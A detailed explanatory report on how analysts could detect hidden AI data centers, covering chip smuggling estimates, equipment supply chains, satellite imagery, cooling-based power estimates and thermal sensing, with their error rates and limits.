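Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, or about 100,000 at typical prices. Two countries' trade figures can also differ without smuggling, for example when goods only pass through a port. The comparison also depends on Chinese customs having recorded the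 servers on arrival, and a state that wanted to hide a project could keep its imports out of the published figures.

A sudden rise in trade is even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. Smuggling might explain some of the increase, but Malaysia was also building data centers, and buyers everywhere had reason to stock up before new American export rules took effect.

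A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 15% of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips, so smuggling could supply one, but gathering the chips would be difficult. Reporters found that many sellers handled dozens of chips a month. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. When a broker arranged a $120 million purchase for a Chinese appliance company, Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation because the order was so large. A state could collect chips in hundreds of small lots, but each purchase would involve more people who might talk.

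### Transformers, turbines, generators and chillers

Chips fit in hand luggage, but the equipment that powers and cools them does not. A site with 100,000 H100s, drawing about 200 MW, would need at least two or three large transformers. Backing up the whole supply would take nearly 70 diesel generators of 3 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten describe air-cooled chillers rated at a few hundred tons of refrigeration each. A 400-ton unit removes about 1.4 MW of heat, so the site would need around 100 of them. If the site generated its own power, it would also need gas turbines or many engines.

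Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, build most of the world's large gas turbines. More companies make large transformers, but they build each one to order. A big transformer can weigh over 100 tonnes and travel on a special trailer, rail car or barge. In 2025 buyers commonly waited two years or more for a large transformer, and turbine makers were taking orders for delivery near the end of the decade. Chillers and diesel generators come from many more suppliers and usually arrive sooner.

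Long waits for equipment help a searcher because the order exists years before the building does. A government could ask manufacturers on its own territory for their order books and check whether each large unit has a plausible destination. It would have to check more than the buyer's name, since a national grid company may buy hundreds of transformers and decide later where they go. A secret project could take one of those transformers, buy used equipment, or install many small engines in place of a few large turbines. It could also leave out the backup generators, since a training run can save its progress and restart after a power cut, though the owner would lose some time.

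Public trade records alone are too coarse to trace equipment to an undeclared data center. The international customs classification puts every liquid-filled transformer above 10 megavolt-amperes, a size that can supply about 10 MW, under one code, and almost all non-aircraft gas turbines above 5 MW under another. The codes do not distinguish a data center's transformer from one for a steelworks or a solar farm. Shipping records sometimes name the buyer and the model, but they are incomplete and omit goods that never cross a border.

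Every item on the list also has many innocent buyers. Hospitals, airports and factories buy diesel generators, and oil fields and power companies buy turbines. According to American survey figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of commercial floor space.

A combination of deliveries is more informative than a single one. Transformers for 200 MW could supply a steelworks, and chillers could be for a hospital, but a data center is one of the few facilities that would need 200 MW of transformers, 100 chillers and large quantities of network equipment at the same address. The searcher would still have to exclude a cryptocurrency mine or a chip factory, and would need delivery addresses, which trade statistics do not contain. Deliveries are therefore more useful to an outside analyst for checking a site already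 under suspicion than for finding a new one.

### When a country makes its own

China makes and exports large numbers of large transformers, diesel generators and chillers, so a hidden project there could buy all three without appearing in a foreign company's order book or any customs record. China depends more on foreign technology for the largest gas turbines, but a site connected to the grid does not need them. Following deliveries inside China would require human sources, intercepted communications or luck with satellite images of equipment in transit.

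Domestic chips also weaken the count. Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain, so records from TSMC and its suppliers do not cover them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but 4% of Nvidia's 2025 sales would still be roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times what Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia contains. If an estimate of that size were too low by a factor of 1.5, the uncounted chips would be enough to fill two more such campuses.

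Analysts also disagree about which input to count. SemiAnalysis calculated that the factories of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) a year if they made nothing else. Epoch AI looks at high-bandwidth memory, which a die needs to become a useful AI chip and which China struggles to make. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. These findings are compatible because many of the dies SMIC could make would lack the memory needed for finished chips. Memory supply is therefore the better guide for now to how many uncounted chips China could have made. It will become less reliable as Chinese memory production grows, which Epoch AI expects by 2028.

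A hidden site that used Huawei's less efficient chips would be harder to find by counting chips, but it would need more power and cooling equipment.

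## Searching satellite images for construction and cooling equipment

A secret project can gather its chips in small lots, but it has to run them in a building with power and cooling equipment, most of which satellites can photograph. Searchers usually start with free, low-resolution images of a whole region, in which they look for cleared land and new roofs. They then get sharper images of the candidate sites and look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Finally, they compare images from different months to date each stage of construction. Analysts have successfully identified equipment and dated construction at dozens of sites. They have much less experience searching a whole region for unknown sites, because they have usually learned where to look from a permit or a news story.

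### Scanning a region for new construction

Most of the free images come from Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites that photographs nearly all the world's land about every five days. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters. A 100 MW facility with 20,000 square meters on one level would fill about 200 pixels, and a 10 MW facility of 2,000 square meters about 20. An analyst can see a field become bare earth and then a pale roof, but usually can't tell what the building is for, because most cooling units cover about a pixel or less.

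Sharper images are too expensive to buy for a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists reports commercial prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, one set of images of China would cost about $144 million, and working out when something was built takes several sets. An intelligence service with its own satellites doesn't pay these prices, but its sharpest cameras photograph narrow strips of ground, so it also has to choose where to point them.

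Epoch AI describes one search that went through all these steps. Its analysts learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. They knew that some were in Madison County, so they looked over satellite images of it and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in on the buildings and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometers, so knowing the county ruled out more than 99.9% of the area of the United States.

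Land clearing is easy to measure where plants grew before. Healthy plants reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little red light, and analysts combine the two into an index from −1 to 1. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* tracked this index in Sentinel-2 images. At 19 sites it changed detectably when construction began, and at 14 it fell by 0.15 or more, with a median fall of 0.35. The change would be smaller at a desert site, and a new warehouse on farmland would cause about the same change as a data center there.

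Software can do the first search of a large area. According to Space Today, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, has a program called SMART that searches combined data from many satellites for large construction projects anywhere on Earth. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped the world's commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines from satellite images and dated their construction, though removing false detections took a lot of work. Unlike wind turbines, which look much the same everywhere, data centers vary by company and country. The Federation of American Scientists considers automatic detection of data centers still mostly an idea, because it would require many training images and a reliable way to exclude other industrial buildings.

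A search for cleared land would also miss a data center in an existing factory. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a planned site at a Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, which already has a substation. xAI put Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory. The first visible changes at such sites may be new cooling units and generators around the old building. A searcher would need sharp images of existing factories as well as new buildings to catch these changes.

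### Cloud, darkness and radar

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. If a satellite passes every five days and cloud hides the site on 70% of passes, each independent of the others, the chance of no clear image is about 12% in a month and 1% in two months. Real cloudy seasons cause longer gaps, but construction usually takes a year or more, so cloud will more often delay a discovery than prevent it. Cloud is a bigger problem when the target is a brief event, such as a delivery of transformers.

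Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they can work at night and through cloud. Steel frames and walls return strong echoes, and a new building therefore appears as a bright patch on ground that used to look dull. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites provide free radar images with a resolution of roughly 5 by 20 meters, and commercial satellites can show details smaller than half a meter. However, radar images are grainy and distort tall objects, which makes it hard to count fans or tell a chiller from a generator. This makes radar more useful for noticing construction than for identifying it. The Federation of American Scientists leaves the use of radar on data centers to future research, so searchers have to judge the method mostly by how it performs on other buildings.

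### Telling a data center from a warehouse

A data center's main features are recognizable in satellite images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a data hall is usually the largest building on the site and has a flat, pale roof. If a building of that size has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, it is probably a warehouse.

Backup generators and cooling units can both look like rows of boxes, but only the cooling units have fans on top. A cooling tower has a few large fans, and an air-cooled chiller has many small ones. At 30 centimeters per pixel, a tower fan 5.5 meters across spans about 18 pixels, while a chiller fan about a meter across spans only three, so counting chiller fans requires the sharpest commercial images. Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks.

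Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, generators and a substation together to identify data centers, because each also appears at other kinds of site. Not all three may be visible at a data center. In the United Arab Emirates and China, the substation may be indoors, and a nearby substation may belong to a neighbor.

Analysts can also compare the amount of cooling equipment with the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of large cooling towers next to a building of 2,000 square meters would therefore be unusual.

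Satellite images taken before the roof goes on show the foundations and may allow an analyst to estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Someone who becomes suspicious of a finished building can look for such an image in a satellite company's archive. The owner can't remove archived images, even if they later cover the cooling equipment.

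### From fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how the heat each one can remove depends on its visible features. For an air-cooled chiller, the main feature is the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model, and across the different types Epoch AI also uses the diameter of the fans and the floor space a unit takes up. It then applies this formula:

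IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment must remove along with the computers' heat. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives the facility's power.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses these figures to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. Epoch AI can check this estimate against a permit, which lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's rule of thumb is 3 gallons a minute for each "ton" of cooling, and a cooling-tower ton removes 4,396 watts of heat. This gives 48,160 tons, or 212 MW, which is within 1% of the estimate from the image.

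The model's estimate of cooling capacity was correct, but Epoch AI estimates that each Omaha building has only 79 MW of IT power. Spare equipment, or towers that serve more than one building, could explain the difference. Without other evidence, an analyst who counted every fan correctly could still estimate more than twice the real IT power.

Epoch AI had more evidence to compare at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. The images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which its analysts recognized as air-cooled chillers. The analysts had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, some from direct reports and others from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. They settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 824 MW of IT power for the whole site, or 103 MW per building, so the 147 MW figure implies a peak PUE of about 1.43. All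 eight buildings together could draw about 1,180 MW, though the lowest and highest estimates would put the total at 1,110 and 1,520 MW. That difference of about 400 MW is roughly twice what 100,000 H100s need.

Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending partly on fan speed. Errors in practice have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, which makes this a weaker test. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 70 to 140 MW.

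Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. The analysts caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a similar mistake at a smaller site might produce a plausible figure.

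Estimating computing power from electrical power adds more uncertainty. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone had far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably didn't hold powerful AI chips and left it out. The shape of the buildings alone would have suggested a much larger AI site.

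For the four buildings with dense cooling, the model gave 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI multiplied this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area, to get about 217 MW. One of the four buildings was not yet running, so the current estimate is 170 MW. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the buildings held. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

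### Dating construction

The Federation of American Scientists lists the visible stages of construction in order: clearing the site, laying out the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, outer walls, power and cooling equipment, and commissioning. The dates below are for the first buildings at two sites. Several are the dates of the first image to show a stage, which may have happened earlier.

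| Stage | Stargate Abilene | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | May 2024 | October 2023 |
| Outside complete or nearly so | June 2025 | February 2025 |
| Running | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Total time | About 16 months | 20 months |

The September date for Abilene comes from Cleanview, a company that tracks American power and data center projects, and refers to the first 200 MW. Larger sites can take longer. Those that Epoch AI followed in 2025 took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of facility power. A searcher who checks a region every three months would have about four chances to notice even the fastest of these projects before it reached that size. But these companies were building in the open, and a project that reused an old factory could show visible construction for a much shorter time.

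A finished building may still be empty. At one point Epoch AI listed four of the Abilene buildings as complete but not confirmed to be running. It counted only 412 MW for the site, half the later total. Forecasts based on construction progress can also be wrong. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus to reach 1 gigawatt in January 2026. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the date in March, based on Cleanview's own analysis of satellite images.

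Ordinary images sometimes show that a building is running. At Horinger, analysts saw water vapor above a cooling tower, cars parked in front of a building, and colored "ghosts" on some of the fans. Moving blades produce these ghosts because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes snow in the fan holes of some chillers at a site in northern China in December 2025. Epoch AI inferred that those chillers were off and that the ones without snow were on, since warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow. In such cold weather a working data center might need only some of its chillers, so snow on a few is weak evidence that the halls are empty. Heat images can provide more direct evidence of whether a building is running.

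### Comparing images with what companies announced

The Federation of American Scientists checked company announcements against satellite images of a data center site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building the data center, announced the project on October 15, 2024, describing 20 halls of 5 MW each and saying that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground. An image from May, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. An analyst who didn't know what was planned could hardly have identified those yards as the start of a data center.

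Later announcements were less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists says Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The company had originally said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 for the first phase. The images made the original date look unrealistic well before it passed.

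The second case was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, where the aim was to identify equipment at a site already in operation. The images showed three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the larger one, so the analyst inferred that it could supply about 150 MW. The utility's later statements were consistent with this estimate. The method relied on the published capacity of a similar substation nearby, and someone searching for a data center in a secretive country might not have that information.

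Colossus 1 also had both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's method put the site at about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. The range includes the published figure but is too wide to show whether an owner had understated the site's size by half.

Images gave clearer evidence about the gas turbines, because comparing a count of turbines with a written limit is easier than estimating computing power from fans. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation argues that satellite images could also have revealed the excess.

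### Automatic classifiers and false alarms

The best public evidence on the smallest data center that software can recognize comes from an image classifier Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They use the result to support their view that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, but acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis and does not establish the smallest site that anyone could detect.

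Four sites are too few to measure a miss rate. Missing all four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate from about 47% to 100%. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. For the larger sites, Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many the classifier found. If it found 10 out of 10, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, and if it found 30 out of 30, the rate could be almost 10%. These calculations assume that future targets resemble the test sites, which a hidden data center may not.

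Koopmanschap and Barten do not give a false-alarm rate either, and a national search depends heavily on that rate. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial buildings worth checking, five of them conceal data centers, and the software finds all five.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent buildings flagged | Share of flagged buildings that are real targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
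| 0.1% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 33% |

Software that correctly rules out 99% of innocent buildings would still produce 200 false alarms for every real target. That might be acceptable for a first pass, since checking all 1,000 flagged buildings with sharper images, at $1,000 each, would cost a government about $1 million. Analysts could quickly dismiss the ordinary warehouses, but the sharper images would help less with the buildings most like data centers, such as cryptocurrency mines and chip factories. Being on the list would be a weak reason for an inspection and an even weaker one for sabotage.

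The software would also flag data centers that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, few enough that a searcher with a good register could rule out the legitimate ones fairly easily. With a poor register, many legitimate sites would remain suspects.

### Searching without permits and news

Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases, and uses satellite images mainly to locate and measure them. Permits are especially useful in the United States, where data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes a site plan. When Epoch AI can't locate a site in images, it often finds a more precise address by searching for text in permits and similar documents.

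Others have found large numbers of sites from documents. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* lists environmental permits, company websites, investor filings and local news as its most common sources, and does not mention satellite images. The search took three people most of a summer. Companies often conceal their identity when planning a data center by using other names, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC, but the documents can still reveal a lot. A Texas database contained 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center.

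Images alone have revealed some data centers. While studying Meta's Prometheus site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI noticed Amazon and Microsoft data centers that it had not known about. But New Albany was already a well-known data center area. The Federation of American Scientists is doubtful about searches that start with no location, because the buildings of even very large sites may look too generic.

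Published successes don't show how often analysts miss hidden sites, because somebody had already reported almost every site in the databases, and the sites that nobody reported are missing from the comparison. A fairer test would be to have analysts search a region where an independent party knows every data center, without access to any documents or news, and count how many they find.

Without documents, a searcher also loses the easiest way to rule out innocent buildings, such as a refrigerated warehouse whose permit would explain its row of cooling units. The size estimate also becomes less certain, because there may be nothing to check the cooling model against. For Alibaba's Zhangbei site, for example, Epoch AI relies on satellite images, the cooling model and the efficiency of the chips it thinks Alibaba uses. It estimates 169 MW of IT power but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because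 it assumes the site uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. If the building held H100s instead, it could hold about 117,000.

Analysts can measure large data centers in China without the kind of permits available for American sites, but this doesn't show that they could find a secret one. Chinese authorities and companies publicize many of their data centers. Chen, in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, describes one cluster in Inner Mongolia and what attracts companies such as Alibaba to it. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives the type and minimum number of chips for a site still under construction. At Horinger, a local government notice that one building was complete helped Epoch AI estimate when it would start running. Cottier and Bye's broad search for other large Chinese sites covered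 the major hubs. A state hiding a project might avoid these hubs, although it could also hide the project among the many similar buildings there.

In November 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Each new site tends to add less coverage. The first 13 averaged more than one percentage point each, and the next 73 added about 0.4 points each, although the world total was also growing.

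China's known sites hold a small part of its AI computing power. Cottier and Bye identify only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If those two are about the same size as Horinger, the three together have around 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly 2 million at the end of 2025, so the three would hold about an eighth of the total. Much of the rest is probably in smaller, ordinary data centers. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 6% of the computing power outside those three sites.

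## Telling from heat whether a site is running

A finished data center can stand empty for months, and ordinary satellite images only sometimes show whether its cooling fans are turning. Heat is better evidence, because a site that draws 150 MW of power has to release about 150 MW of heat. A heat image can help show whether a building is running and which cooling units are working. There is little public evidence on how often analysts read such images correctly, and most of it comes from companies that sell the images.

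### What a thermal sensor measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and the amount rises steeply with temperature:

radiation per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature^4

The temperature is in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and emissivity is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the material. A surface at 27°C with an emissivity near 1 emits about 460 watts per square meter, and about 6 watts more for each extra degree. A thermal sensor records part of this radiation, and software uses it to calculate the surface temperature. The sensor does not measure how much electricity the building uses.

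The conversion to temperature can also produce errors. Concrete and most paints have an emissivity around 0.9, but for bare metal it can be as low as 0.1. Bare metal mostly reflects the sky, which is very cold on a clear night, so a warm metal roof can look colder than the grass around it. *HeatMat* (2026), a computer simulation of heat in cities, reproduced the pattern of warm and cool surfaces in a satellite image of Detroit but not the absolute temperatures, possibly because the image wasn't corrected for the effects of air and materials. Comparing two similar surfaces within one image is safer than trusting the temperature of either.

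### Where 150 megawatts of heat goes

A site that releases 150 MW of heat from 10 hectares averages 1,500 watts per square meter, compared with about 1,000 from the midday sun. This heat can still be hard to detect because not all of it leaves as radiation. If it did, the whole site would have to be at about 160°C.

Real sites are far cooler because pumps and fans carry the heat to chillers or cooling towers, which release it into moving air. Thermal satellites work at wavelengths that pass easily through air, so their images show the equipment that the hot air has warmed but hardly show the air itself. Construction Dive reports that Arizona State University researchers measured the air leaving air-cooled equipment at four data centers near Phoenix and found it 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) warmer than the surrounding air.

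A satellite can record only a small part of the heat a site releases, as a rough calculation shows. Removing 150 MW takes a little over 100 chillers of the size described earlier. At about 30 square meters each, they would cover roughly 3,000 square meters. If their upper surfaces are 10°C warmer than their surroundings, they radiate an extra 0.2 MW, or just over 0.1% of the total.

The roof of the server hall is an even weaker clue. A modern insulated roof lets through around 0.2 watts of heat per square meter for each degree of difference between inside and outside. If the hall is 20°C warmer than the night air, its roof lets through 4 watts per square meter, enough to warm the outer surface by about 0.3°C. To tell whether a hall is running, an analyst therefore has to look at its cooling equipment and transformers. Clark (2026) correctly says in *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises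 Major Privacy Concerns* that SatVu's newer satellite can't look through walls, but also says that it can detect movement inside buildings. The satellite could do so only if the movement changed the temperature of an outside surface.

### Why night images help and evaporation hurts

Buildings can be 20 to 35°C warmer to the touch than grass on a sunny day, according to the writer Andy Masley. The sun warms an empty warehouse in the same way, and the difference is larger than the one the chillers produce. The sun's effect fades after sunset, but concrete stays warm for hours, so thermal images are most useful shortly before dawn.

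Cold nights also help distinguish data centers from other buildings with chillers. Offices and shopping centers need little or no cooling on a winter night, while a working data center still has to remove heat equal to nearly all the power it draws. Finding warm cooling equipment at 4 a.m. in January would rule out many of those other buildings, but not a cryptocurrency mine or a factory that runs all night. As with the snowy chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, a few cold units don't prove that a hall is empty.

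Evaporative cooling weakens the heat signal because much of the heat leaves as water vapor. On a hot, dry afternoon, the humid air leaving a cooling tower can be cooler than the air that went in. In winter the tower is usually warmer than its surroundings, so it is easier to pick out, though thick fog above the fans can hide them. A site that sends its heat into a river may have no warm cooling equipment outdoors, so the searcher would have to look for warm water instead.

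Clouds block almost all thermal infrared, so no thermal satellite can monitor a site in all weather. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a sales page for investors, is therefore wrong to promise oversight that works "regardless of weather".

### Comparing the satellites

Two free sources of thermal images are detailed enough to be somewhat useful for individual sites. The American Landsat satellites take thermal images with pixels 100 meters across, and each satellite returns to the same place every 16 days. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has 70-meter pixels and passes over at varying times of day, including at night. According to NASA, ECOSTRESS covers only latitudes between 52° north and 52° south, which includes nearly all of China but excludes most of Russia. MODIS, an older NASA instrument, covers the whole world daily but with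 much larger pixels.

The last two columns of the table show the largest temperature rise that chillers could cause in one pixel, assuming the chillers are 10°C warmer than their surroundings and all fit inside the pixel. The 10 MW site has seven chillers.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Area of a pixel | 150 MW site | 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS (enhanced) | 500 m | 250,000 m² | 0.1°C | 0.01°C |
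| Landsat | 100 m | 10,000 m² | 3°C | 0.2°C |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 4,900 m² | 6°C | 0.4°C |
| SatVu's HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 12 m² | 10°C | 10°C |

Landsat and ECOSTRESS might therefore show a large site starting up, especially if the chillers stand close together. If their heat is spread over four Landsat pixels, the 3°C rise becomes less than 1°C, which is easy to mistake for measurement error. A 10 MW site would probably be undetectable by either sensor. If cloud hides a site on 70% of passes, one Landsat satellite gets a clear image about every 53 days on average.

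HotSat-2 has pixels small enough to separate neighboring rows of chillers, partly because it uses shorter wavelengths than Landsat, and a telescope of a given size resolves finer detail at shorter wavelengths. Teague and colleagues give its range as about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Sunlight contains some radiation at these wavelengths, so daytime images mix reflected sunlight with heat. The World Meteorological Organization lists the satellite in an orbit that crosses the equator at noon. Such an orbit crosses again around midnight on the other side of the Earth, so about half of the satellite's passes are at night.

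Each HotSat image covers 16 square kilometers. Covering China once would take 600,000 images, so an analyst would use the satellite to check a suspected site rather than to search a country.

SatVu has had few satellites to check sites with. Its first worked from June to December 2023, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*. The second, HotSat-2, did not launch until March 30, 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that it began commercial operations in June. The company has since released the first images from a third satellite, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026). It plans a group of ten, which Payload, a space industry newsletter, says could offer up to 20 revisits a day. Another company, Hydrosat (2026), has announced a group of thermal satellites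 called Osiris that would revisit daily. If these plans succeed, an analyst could follow a site from night to night, which is hard with two satellites and many paying customers.

### What the companies have demonstrated

On December 16, 2025, SatVu published the image mentioned earlier of active and dormant equipment at a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The company said it showed "near-real-time activity", but SatVu had no working satellite at the time, so the image probably dates from 2023. The release didn't estimate the mine's power use or compare the image with the operator's records. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, repeated the company's account without an outside check. The image is good evidence that a satellite can record differences in heat between parts of a site, but it can't show how often SatVu interprets them correctly.

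SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 captured activity at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced its first products refined from domestic crude oil. However, SatVu released the image on May 7, after the announcement. A prediction published beforehand would have been a stronger test. Refineries are also easier targets than data centers because their flares and furnaces are far hotter than any chiller.

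The case closest to a searcher's problem is a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, owned by the cloud company Nebius. An industry database listed the first 50 MW building as operational since October 2025. SynMax, which sells data on energy projects, doubted this and flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site on March 9, 2026. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that the cooling units on the roof were in place but uniformly cold, and concludes that the building was not running.

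That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a single drone flight in early March, and a building with only a few servers under test might have needed very little outdoor cooling. SynMax was also advertising its drone flights and did not report any confirmation from Nebius. The evidence about the second building is stronger. The database listed it as operational too, but the drone's ordinary, non-thermal photographs showed workers still putting up its steel frame. Because that listing was wrong, SynMax's account of the first building is easier to believe.

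A drone can record much finer detail than a satellite, but it has to fly near the building. Treaty inspectors might get permission for that, but an intelligence service would be taking a serious risk by flying one over another state's territory.

### Do data centers warm the ground around them?

Free satellite data would be enough to find many data centers if they noticeably warmed the land for kilometers around. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) appeared to find such warming. The study used MODIS surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 for 8,472 data centers outside dense cities. For each site, it compared the temperature in the month the data center opened with the average over the preceding months or years, after removing seasonal changes. The rise averaged about 2°C and ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. The study measured a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometers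 away and some effect out to 10 kilometers.

Masley argues that the measured warming came from new buildings rather than waste heat. One enhanced MODIS pixel covers 250,000 square meters. If 25,000 square meters of grass become roofs and pavement that are 20°C warmer, the pixel's average temperature rises by 2°C, even if the building is empty. New roads and warehouses nearby could explain the warming farther out.

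Masley also checks whether waste heat could explain the warming. A circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometers has an area of about 8 million square meters, so a 100 MW data center releases 12.5 watts per square meter over that area. Keeping outdoor ground 1.5°C warmer, the rise he reads from the study's graph at that distance, takes at least 15 watts per square meter, so the heat would be too little even if all of it reached the ground. Masley assumes that 2% to 5% does, which gives a rise of only 0.02 to 0.05°C. That share is his own estimate, but waste heat would still not explain the warming if the true share were several times higher.

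Most of the sites were also much smaller than 100 MW. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, Judge (2026) puts them at around 10 to 20 MW and says that roofs and car parks alone could explain the rise. The institute serves the data center industry, which has an interest in that conclusion, but independent researchers have raised the same objection (Fortune, 2026).

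It remains unexplained why the temperature jumped when the sites opened, since construction should have warmed them earlier and more gradually. Masley suspects errors in the opening dates but admits that he can't account for the jump. Waste heat doesn't explain it well either, because operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years. The smallest recorded change, a rise of 0.3°C, is also odd, because ordinary weather should have made at least a few of several thousand sites cooler than their long-term average. Repeating the analysis with night-time data and a comparison group of new warehouses would help settle the question. For now, the study is poor evidence that MODIS can find data centers.

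Landsat has not provided a clean test either. The Pulitzer Center describes how journalists at Amenaza Roboto, a Uruguayan outlet, used 25 years of Landsat data to examine a 12 MW data center and found it warmer than its surroundings. They attributed the warmth to the servers, but a roof and a car park would also be warmer than fields.

The Arizona State University study avoids the problem of hot roofs because it measured air temperature. The university's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) calls it the first study to do this directly both upwind and downwind of data centers. The researchers found that the exhaust warmed neighborhoods about 500 meters away by 0.7 to 2.2°C. Someone who can drive around a suspected site with good thermometers might therefore notice that it is running, but a satellite recording surface temperatures would detect little or none of this warming.

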